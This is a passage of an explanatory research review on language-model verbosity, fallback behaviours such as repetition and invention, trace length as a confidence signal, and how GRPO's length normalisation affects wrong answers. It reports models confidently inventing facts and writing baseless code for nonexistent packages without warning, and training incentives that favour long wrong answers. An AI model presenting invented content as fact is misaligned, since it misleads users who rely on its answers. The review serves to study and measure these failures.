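| Additional helpful information | about 21% |
| Irrelevant text, including repetition | about 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | about 11.5% |
| Conversational phrases, such as "I hope that helps!" | about 5.2% |
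| Redundant information | about 2% (the remainder) |

Much of what the Phi-3 models wrote was irrelevant, whereas most of what the GPT models wrote was the minimal answer. Models from the same family produced similar mixes of text, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to training.

The study does not show how much of the surplus text came from uncertainty. Its categories don't include hedges or alternative answers, and the researchers did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A list of alternatives such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" might well have counted as a minimal answer. The study establishes that a lot of the surplus text has an ordinary explanation, such as politeness, background information or a failure to stop.

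It also tested ways to shorten responses. Adding "Answer briefly" cut the length by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" cut it by about 60%. Stopping a response early would have been riskier, because the minimal answer did not come first in about 19% of the marked responses.

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* reports that the shorter responses were better, but it measured quality with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that penalizes surplus words. Precision rose substantially and recall fell slightly. This is good evidence that prompts can remove padding, but it doesn't show that the shorter responses contained more of the right answer.

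Telling a model to be brief can also change the content of its answer. Asked how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television, Google's Gemma-2-9B recommended AirPlay 2 when told to give only the minimal answer, but when told to answer briefly, it began with instructions to turn on Miracast, a different technology. A user therefore can't assume that a short answer has the same content as a longer one.

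### What brevity can do for a model that does not know

A shorter answer can avoid errors by leaving out claims that nobody asked for, such as a date in a biography that the model is unsure of. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Asking for more text lowered the share of individual facts supported by Wikipedia or a web search, from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words.

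When a question asks for a single fact, such as a date, even a short answer must include that fact, and a word limit doesn't help the model know it. Suppose a model gives 1987 a probability of 40%, 1988 35% and 1989 25%. It could answer "1987, 1988 or possibly 1989", which shows that it is unsure and is certain to include the right year if those probabilities are accurate. If it has to give one year, its best choice is 1987, which will be wrong 60% of the time. The user sees the same answer whether the model gave 1987 a probability of 40% or 99%.

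Brevity can remove a sign of doubt without reducing the doubt. An operator who asks for short answers may get text that looks more decisive but contains just as many errors, and a rule that flags long answers will flag fewer answers. The loss is limited because models seldom showed doubt to begin with. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

A short answer can still express doubt if the prompt allows it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes a prompt that limits the model to one sentence but tells it to hedge when unsure. "Probably 1987" is only one word longer than "1987", and "I don't know" would fit even the ten-word limit in Hakim's experiment.

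## What models write when they run out of known facts

A model that lacks a fact does not always respond with a list or a vague phrase. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, describe three other things it may do, which they call fallback behaviors:

- Repetition: the model writes something it has already written.
- Degenerate text: the model follows a pattern with small changes, for example by rephrasing its earlier sentences.
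- Invention (their word is "hallucination"): the model writes a new and plausible but false statement.

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and many were base models, trained only to continue a text. Tests on newer models confirm some of the findings but not all.

### Lists with more places than answers

Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty instead of measuring it, by asking for 25 answers to each of 95 trivia questions they had written with short, complete sets of correct answers. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1. The rings have five colors, so a model that knows all five still has 20 places to fill.

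They also used 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia, and a version of those questions rewritten to be about subjects that don't exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. For a test without lists, they asked for biographies of 125 people, from very obscure to very well known.

The main comparison used Pythia, a family of research models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same data in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, copies of Pythia and OLMo saved partway through training, and versions with extra training to follow instructions.

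A program labelled each item in a list. An item already in the list was a repetition, whether right or wrong. A new item was correct if it matched a correct answer and an invention if it didn't. In a list of 25 planets in our solar system, a model named the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the last 12 places by repeating four of those five names. All five count as inventions even though they are real objects that orbit the Sun, so "invention" here includes wrong guesses as well as things the model made up.

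### From repetition to invention

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more made-up ones, and repeated themselves less. The same shift occurred during the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which mostly repeated itself early on and later gave more answers, both correct and made-up. Instruction training usually had a similar effect. Llama 3 70B was an exception because its instruction-trained version often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer answers of every kind.

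Part of this shift comes from the fixed length of the list. When a prompt asks for 25 items, a model that repeats less must add new items unless it stops early, and base models rarely do. A fairer test left the number 25 out of the prompt. Repetitions still fell from 16.4 per list in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The combined total fell from 19.3 items to 15.9, but the invented share grew from 15% to 39%.

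On the questions about made-up subjects, Pythia models with under a billion parameters filled about 15% of the places with inventions, and larger ones filled over 30%. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

### The order within one output

Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions, as in the list of planets. Stronger models invent more and repeat less than weaker ones, but a given model shifts back towards repetition as its output gets longer.

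To test this, Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of items in each list with random orders. For all 14 models, the real lists followed the sequence far more closely than expected by chance (p < 10⁻⁸). Some of that result, however, comes from how items are labeled. An item counts as a repetition only if it appeared earlier, so no real list can begin with one. If the shuffled lists kept their original labels, some of them began with repetitions, which made the real lists look more orderly by comparison.

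Zhao and colleagues found good evidence that GPT-4o starts inventing facts when it runs out of correct ones. They asked it for 400-word biographies that covered either one topic, such as a person's early life, or two topics in 200 words each. When they compared the same topics at the same total length, splitting the text between early life and career raised the share of supported facts from 86.0% to 88.3%. Two other pairs of topics gave similar gains.

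They also tested whether early mistakes cause later ones by replacing a biography's first sentence with a false version. This hardly changed the accuracy of the rest (91.2%, compared with 90.8% for the original). They propose that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with less certain ones.

Degenerate text is harder to count, so Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its length. The ratio was typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. For biographies by weaker models, it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and it declined more slowly for those by stronger models.

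### Why random sampling trades repetition for invention

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, in which the system always picks the most probable next token. Random sampling sometimes picks a less probable one, and a setting called temperature controls how often. As Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, but it invented more and gave fewer correct answers.

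Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer a mechanism that could explain the trade. Suppose that, in the training text, a writer at a certain point repeats something with probability *p* and otherwise moves on to the one right continuation. If a model can't tell that continuation from *n* − 1 others, the best it can learn is to give repetition a probability of *p* and each of the *n* continuations (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each continuation gets only 0.14, so repetition is the most probable single choice:

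| | Repeats | Moves on correctly | Moves on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sampling | 30% | 14% | 56% |

Pipis and colleagues derived this for steps in a reasoning trace, but the same calculation applies to the next item in a list. Sampling prevents most of the repetition but adds no information about which continuation is right, so most of the new text is wrong.

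Sampling can also miss correct answers that the model has learned. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling from the unmodified probabilities picks a different token 49% of the time. This may be why Pythia-12B gave fewer correct answers at higher temperatures.

### What has held in newer models

Repetition has become rare in the answers that users read. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Of the baseless responses, 66% contained no warning, 19% gave a warning but still supplied the code, and 13% solved a different task. Only 1.5% were degenerate, a category that covers repeated text, placeholders and missing answers. These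 shares are approximate, because the model that assigned the categories agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. Sixteen of the 17 models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the low rate of repetition.

Repetition has returned in reasoning traces, however. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if one long phrase appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems. Both results fit the 2024 ordering, although mathematics problems test more than factual recall. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but smaller models still wrote longer traces than larger ones.

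A trace can also run on without looping. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 28 of 361 prompts without arriving at an answer. Its text was coherent deliberation throughout. With a limit eight times as high, it still failed to answer five of the 28.

Visible floundering sometimes reaches users too. The news site Futurism described ChatGPT "stammering" when people asked about a seahorse emoji, which does not exist.

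The finding that larger models invent more has held up less well. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the models tested by Dasu and colleagues wrote baseless code:

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84 | 49 | 32 |
| Uses something that does not exist | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| Uses a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package | 100 | 90 | 85 |

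Larger models did better on every type, though only slightly on nonexistent packages. The smallest models were also the oldest, so some of the improvement may come from newer training methods.

Within a single family of models, the pattern is less regular. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about things that don't exist, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". When asked what such a name meant, the smallest Qwen 3 model gave an invented account 31% of the time. The rate fell to 10% for the model with 14 billion parameters, then rose to 24% for the one with 32 billion. For Llama 3, it was 8% with 8 billion parameters and 24% with 70 billion. Yet in *HalluLens* (2025), another test with made-up names, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11% of the names as real, while the smaller Llama 3.3 70B accepted 67%.

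A model's size is a poor predictor of how often it invents answers, because many newer models have learned to decline questions, which the models in the 2024 study seldom did. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave an account that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined 31% and invented an answer to 30%, while Gemma declined about 3% and invented an answer to 59%. Models that know about the same amount can thus differ widely in what they write when they don't know the answer.

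Instructions to decline can also work better than they did in 2024, when Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and nearly all of them invented more. But that prompt also specified a list of 25, so its instructions conflicted. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models invented answers to 30–50% of questions by default. An instruction to abstain lowered this to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

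On the latest models, the best evidence comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, defines a hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. When it lacked a complete answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial one. Going by the 2024 ordering, a model that small should have repeated itself instead.

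The strongest models have also improved overall. The test's net score adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

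### Inventions that are no longer than true answers

Some long outputs result from a failure to stop rather than an attempt to cover several answers. Enumeration, one of the five forms of verbosity in the Penn State study, can raise the chance that a list includes the right answer, but the 12 repeated names in the list of planets could not, because the model had already written them all. Excess length is a useful warning of this kind of failure, but a check for repeated phrases would detect it more directly.

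Length is much less useful for detecting a fluent invention. In one request, Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of them failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an installation command, examples, options and a security tip, much as it might have for a real package.

The inventions in that study were shorter than the more honest responses. Baseless code had a median length of 2,239 characters without a warning and 3,011 with one, while refusals had a median of 2,953. Flagging the longest responses would therefore tend to pick out refusals and warnings before confident inventions. Weaker models invented more often and may also have written less, so the difference could partly reflect which models produced each kind of response. Dasu and colleagues give no median for correct code, which would be the most direct comparison.

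A model that declines to answer can still invent facts if it keeps writing. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had declined to describe something nonexistent, and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. The extra text did harm in those cases, but a user who had asked for a single name would have even less to help them spot an invention, since a made-up name can be as long as a real one.

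## The length of the reasoning as a confidence score

A model that is unsure has far more room to write at length in a reasoning trace than in a short answer. The same model may write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before one answer and ten thousand before the next. Answers that follow long traces are more often wrong, so trace length could work as a rough confidence score even when the answer is a single letter.

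### Trace length before and after reasoning training

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, a study from Apple, is the broadest test of this idea (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025; later presented at an ICML 2026 workshop). It compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Reasoning training had taught all six to write long traces, either by having them imitate a stronger model's traces or by rewarding correct final answers.

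The models answered questions from ten datasets, which cover trivia, science, medical exams and guesses about a person's income from census details. Each of three prompts asked for reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. One wanted the confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", one as a number from 0 to 100, and one asked for five guesses with a confidence for each. The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged here over the datasets and prompts:

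| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
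| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

Trace length was a poor confidence score in the chat models but about as good as stated confidence in the reasoning models. Across the four large reasoning models, the averages were 0.716 for length and 0.718 for stated confidence.

Devic and colleagues' conclusion that length is uninformative before reasoning training is too strong. With the prompt for five guesses, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 0.631, close to R1-Distill's 0.651, and Althoubi found length just as informative in models without reasoning training. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill, Skywork-OR1 and Nemotron) were built from the base version of Qwen2.5, not the chat version, so they differ from the chat models in more than reasoning training. The best comparisons use iw-SFT and the two OpenThinker models, which are the chat models with added training on reasoning traces,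 and length became more informative in all three.

Asking for a confidence estimate might have lengthened the traces by making the model discuss its doubts. To check, the team used a prompt that asked only for an answer. The AUROC of trace length hardly changed, falling from 0.738 to 0.735 for OpenThinker2 and from 0.721 to 0.720 for Skywork-OR1.

An AUROC of 0.72 is useful but far from decisive. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the trace lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Of the 200 answers with the longest traces, about 82 would be wrong and 118 right. That is an error rate of 41%, about twice the overall rate.

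### Adding stated confidence to length

Length and stated confidence don't always pick out the same answers, so a combination can do better than either. They have different units, so Devic and colleagues first standardize them, which means subtracting the average over the dataset and dividing by the standard deviation. Then they add the two. Since high confidence should lower the uncertainty score, it enters with a minus sign:

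score = (length − average length) / SD of length − (confidence − average confidence) / SD of confidence

Suppose traces average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500, and stated confidence averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10:

| Trace length | Stated confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 tokens | 95 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3,000 tokens | 70 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| 6,000 tokens | 90 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

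The last two answers look equally doubtful, one because the model expressed low confidence and the other because it reasoned for a long time.

For the 32B reasoning models, the study reports that the sum of length and stated confidence had the highest AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, though its printed tables give 109. Most of the shortfalls in the other combinations were tiny. The largest, 3.7 points, was on the income questions, where length was a weak signal and adding it to stated confidence, a better one, lowered the AUROC.

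Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. When asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of 5 and favored 85 and 95. If a right and a wrong answer both have a confidence of 95, confidence alone cannot rank them, but their trace lengths almost always differ. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces tended to be wrong more often.

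The method needs no correct answers to learn from, but it can't score a single response on its own because it needs a batch of other responses to calculate the averages and standard deviations.

### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues explain why length carries this information by pointing to forking tokens, an idea they take from researchers at Alibaba. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and computed the entropy of its next-token probabilities at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half the positions, so the model was practically certain what to write next. It was above 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens, at only 20% of positions.

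The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that start a new step or change direction, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus". Those with the lowest were word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at high-entropy positions, accuracy fell much more than when they lowered it everywhere else. The choices at these positions evidently affect the final answer.

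Devic and colleagues turn this into a count of particular words:

1. Run a model on a dataset with random sampling, asking only for the answer.
2. At each position, compute the entropy over the 30 most probable next tokens.
3. For each distinct token, average the entropy over all the positions where the model wrote it.
4. Drop tokens that appear in fewer than 20 responses, such as a name that is only a possible answer to one question.
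5. Keep the 50 tokens with the highest averages.

The uncertainty score is the number of times any of these 50 forking tokens appears in a trace. A token's entropy is averaged over the positions where it appears, so if a model wrote "maybe" at three positions with entropies of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the average would be 1.2. Skywork-OR1's list includes hedges such as "maybe" and "Perhaps", but also "Another", "recap" and "outline", so a forking token does not always express doubt.

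In OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1, the median correlation between trace length and the number of forking tokens was above 0.8. The two scores were also about equally good at predicting errors:

| Score | OpenThinker2 | Skywork-OR1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 | 0.693 | 0.595 |
| Forking tokens | 0.738 | 0.699 | 0.586 |
| Trace length plus forking tokens | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.606 |
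| Sequence probability | 0.744 | 0.711 | 0.630 |

Adding the forking-token count to trace length helped much less than adding stated confidence, which suggests that the count and the length provide nearly the same information. Sequence probability did slightly better, but it isn't independent of length, because it falls as a text grows.

The study also reports how well the single best token predicted errors in each dataset. For OpenThinker2, the average was 0.724, and the best token was "maybe" in seven of the ten datasets. This average is inflated because the researchers tested 50 tokens on each dataset and kept the one that best predicted its errors.

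### Why doubt might lengthen a trace

In the study, a fork is a point where the reasoning could have gone a very different way. A model goes straight to its answer if one continuation is clearly the most likely at every step, but if its probabilities are spread out, it is more likely to write "wait" or "alternatively" and start another line of reasoning, which may take hundreds of tokens and contain forks of its own.

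An experiment in *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) illustrates the mechanism. To make R1-Distill-32B reason for a fixed number of tokens, a program added "Wait," whenever the model began to end its reasoning early. The model then continued and considered other answers. Because the program kept the model from stopping, the experiment doesn't show how much considering other answers lengthens the reasoning when the model is free to finish.

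The high correlation between forks and length is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer texts contain more of every common word. If a model wrote "maybe" five times per 1,000 tokens in every trace, the word would appear 10 times in a 2,000-token trace and 30 times in a 6,000-token trace. The count would track length perfectly and predict errors as well as length does, without explaining either. Devic and colleagues found that the AUROC of the count rose towards that of trace length as they added more words to the list, but this would also happen if the count were only a rough measure of length.

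Wrong traces contain slightly more forks for their length than correct ones. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. On competition problems, words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared 6.7 times per 1,000 tokens in wrong traces and 5.8 times in correct ones. On school problems, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9. In both wrong and correct traces, the model's confidence in its next token dropped sharply at such a word and recovered over about 50 tokens.

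*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) counted similar words in larger models and compared traces of about the same length. Correct traces had fewer of these words in almost every case; the exception was DeepSeek's R1-0528 on mathematics. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the link between forks and wrong answers, but it may still explain most of it.

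### Trace length among equally difficult questions

Trace length, like answer length, might just reflect difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested this with 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems rated by difficulty. OpenThinker2 answered 86.3% of them correctly. Its correct traces grew longer as difficulty rose, but within each difficulty level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

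The test depends on how accurate the difficulty ratings are. Another language model judged how hard each problem looked; the study's main text says it was GPT-4o, and an appendix says Claude. OpenThinker2 might solve one level-6 problem easily and almost always fail another. If it wrote more on the one that was harder for it, length would predict errors within level 6 but reflect only difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that other measures of difficulty, such as how often a model solves a problem in repeated attempts, might match trace length better.

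Comparing several traces for the same question, as *Re²* did, holds difficulty constant without any ratings. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question, left out any that hit the token limit, and compared the shortest trace with the longest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 90 problems from three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
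|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

In all four models, the longest trace fell further below the random one than the shortest rose above it. So an unusually long trace is a fairly strong sign that the answer may be wrong, while an unusually short one is weaker evidence that it is right.

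Mallappa also compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Length had an AUROC of 0.715 on competition problems and 0.636 on school problems, although only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems had both right and wrong answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports that wrong responses were longer than right responses to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for one small model and 5,910 for another.

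The pattern can disappear on very hard questions. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how often each model answered them correctly. On the hardest third of a graduate-level science test, wrong traces were no longer than correct ones in any of the four models. DeepSeek R1-0528 averaged 17,900 tokens for both. The test is multiple choice, so some correct answers there may have been lucky guesses that followed the same kind of reasoning as the wrong ones.

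Someone who only wants a warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't need to know whether a long trace reflects the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty, because either is a reason to check the answer. The distinction matters for the claim that uncertainty makes the text longer. Even comparing traces for the same question doesn't establish that claim, because a bad start can also make a trace longer.

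### Where the signal is weak

Devic and colleagues warn that trace length is a poor confidence score when a model is usually wrong. When prompted to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the four large reasoning models answered 39–46% of the questions correctly on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, and length had an average AUROC of 0.58. On TriviaQA, where they answered 76–80% correctly, the average was 0.79. Stated confidence also tended to predict correctness less well on the harder datasets.

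Factors other than accuracy also matter. The models answered 71–75% of the income questions correctly, but length averaged only 0.63 on them. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes, and a model cannot work out which of them it has been asked about, however long it reasons.

The study's other main limit is that every model in it derives from Qwen2.5, so the result could depend on how Alibaba trained that family. The signal did persist under a modified training algorithm that removes a known incentive for long wrong answers. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) later found it in other families, testing Google's Gemma 4, Mistral's Magistral 1.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on four question sets. The number of tokens generated, most of them reasoning, had an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than the 0.678 for semantic entropy, which required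 ten extra answers per question. The best method, which uses the model's internal state, reached 0.711.

The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the question set, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Braun and colleagues excluded responses that reached the token limit, which makes the test fairer because an unfinished response is very long and will be marked wrong if it contains no answer. The main Apple experiments capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so any unfinished ones that counted as wrong would have made length look more informative than it was.

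### Working longer and padding an answer

The extra words in a trace may be work the model needs to do, unlike the padding in a verbose answer. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the questions that were hardest for them as on the easiest. Even the correct traces were much longer on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones, averaging 14,400 tokens compared with 4,900 for R1-Distill-32B.

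Podolak and Verma found that allowing R1-Distill-32B between 100 and 500 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on 270 questions from 41% to 63%. By contrast, cutting off the verbose answers in the Penn State study hardly lowered their recall.

Reasoning longer cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed R1-Distill's accuracy (51% without reasoning and 53% with it), but raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma gave the reasoning traces to a separate model, which could reconstruct similar confidence scores from the text alone. They suggest that stated confidence may simply summarize the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

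Some of the text in a trace may contribute nothing to the answer. Braun and colleagues asked Gemma 4 simple questions, such as the color of snow, and filled its trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). The answers did not change. Uncertainty scores that add up a value for every token rose with the filler, while several that average over tokens fell, even though the answers were no more or less certain.

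A long trace is not verbosity compensation as defined for answers, because the model may work through several candidates at length and then commit to one in a single word rather than give a vague paragraph. A student might likewise fill pages of scrap paper before writing down one number.

### What a user needs

To use trace length as a warning, a user has to see the trace or know how many tokens it contains, since the length of the final answer is no substitute. A provider that hides the reasoning could still report a token count, which would be enough to measure length but not to count forking tokens.

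As with answer length, the user also needs to know what length is normal for that model and kind of question. On TriviaQA, the three models that Braun and colleagues tested differed so much in their typical lengths that the pooled data had a second peak. A cut-off chosen for one subject may not suit another. When Althoubi fitted length as a predictor of errors on one benchmark and applied it to others, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models, the largest losses of any signal in that study.

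Finally, length can only serve as a confidence score if the model decides when to stop. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, a program made every trace the same number of tokens long, so length could not distinguish one answer from another, though the model's stated confidence still could.

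## Whether training rewards length when the answer is wrong

Wrong answers tend to follow long reasoning traces, possibly because of how models are trained. Training would have this effect only if it favored length more when the model is likely to be wrong. A general reward for length would make all answers longer without changing the difference between doubtful and confident ones. Researchers have proposed or studied three incentives that might favor length in this way: a flaw in a reinforcement learning formula, people's preference for long answers, and benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

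### Dividing the reward by length

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used it to train its R1 reasoning models. The model writes several answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward *R*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

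*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / SD of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Apart from a cap on large changes, the quantity it maximizes is

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ *r*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ

where *G* is the number of answers, |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *r*ᵢₜ is the new probability of token *t* divided by its old one. The term 1/|*o*ᵢ| spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens.

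If a model writes eight answers and four are right, the mean reward and the SD are both 0.5. Right answers then have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The share that each token receives depends on length:

| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer ten times less when the answer is ten times as long. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favors short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. That would make length a sign of error even if the model's uncertainty didn't affect the length of its answers.

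The model can't determine while writing which answers the program will mark wrong, but it could still learn to write more when it often fails, such as on hard questions. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The incentive therefore applies only to questions the model answers correctly some of the time.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that training on incorrect responses contributes significantly to longer outputs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers have roughly equal and opposite effects on length, but larger in a related method called GSPO.

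The flaw is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an earlier method, and found that all five divided by the length of the response, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers kept the habit from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text has the same length.

### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces the division by length with division by a constant. Each token of a wrong answer then gets the same penalty whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, and Dr. GRPO drops this step too.

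They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics with each method. Responses grew longer at first with both, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had started to level off. On five test sets, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. So the division lengthens wrong answers, at least in this setting.

Devic and colleagues at Apple tested whether it also explains why trace length predicts errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, once with each method, and compared the two models after 192 training steps, when their accuracy was similar. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers on the ten datasets from the main study. The middle row is calculated here from the published results:

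| | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length, all ten datasets | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Trace length, without TriviaQA | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.581 |
| Stated confidence, all ten datasets | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

Trace length became slightly more informative with either method, so the effect does not require dividing by length. The difference of 0.006 between the two methods is too small to interpret, because chance alone could produce it with about 1,000 questions per dataset and one training run per method.

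The gains are also small. Dr. GRPO raised the average AUROC across the ten datasets by 0.033, and almost half of that came from TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683. AUROC fell on two datasets. Stated confidence became less informative with both methods, unlike in the larger reasoning models.

The lengths of the TriviaQA traces, in characters, show what the division does:

| | Right answers, mean | Right answers, median | Wrong answers, mean | Wrong answers, median |
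|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 631 | 2,846 | 836 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 921 | 1,314 | 1,093 |

After GRPO, wrong traces were on average 3.6 times as long as right ones, but the median wrong trace was only 1.3 times as long as the median right one. A small number of extremely long traces must account for most of the difference in means. Dr. GRPO cut that difference from 2,051 characters to 311, yet length had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA after Dr. GRPO (0.683) than after GRPO (0.643). AUROC depends only on how traces rank by length, so a few extremely long ones add little to it. GRPO's division by response length seems to have made some wrong traces much longer without making length a better sign that an answer was wrong.

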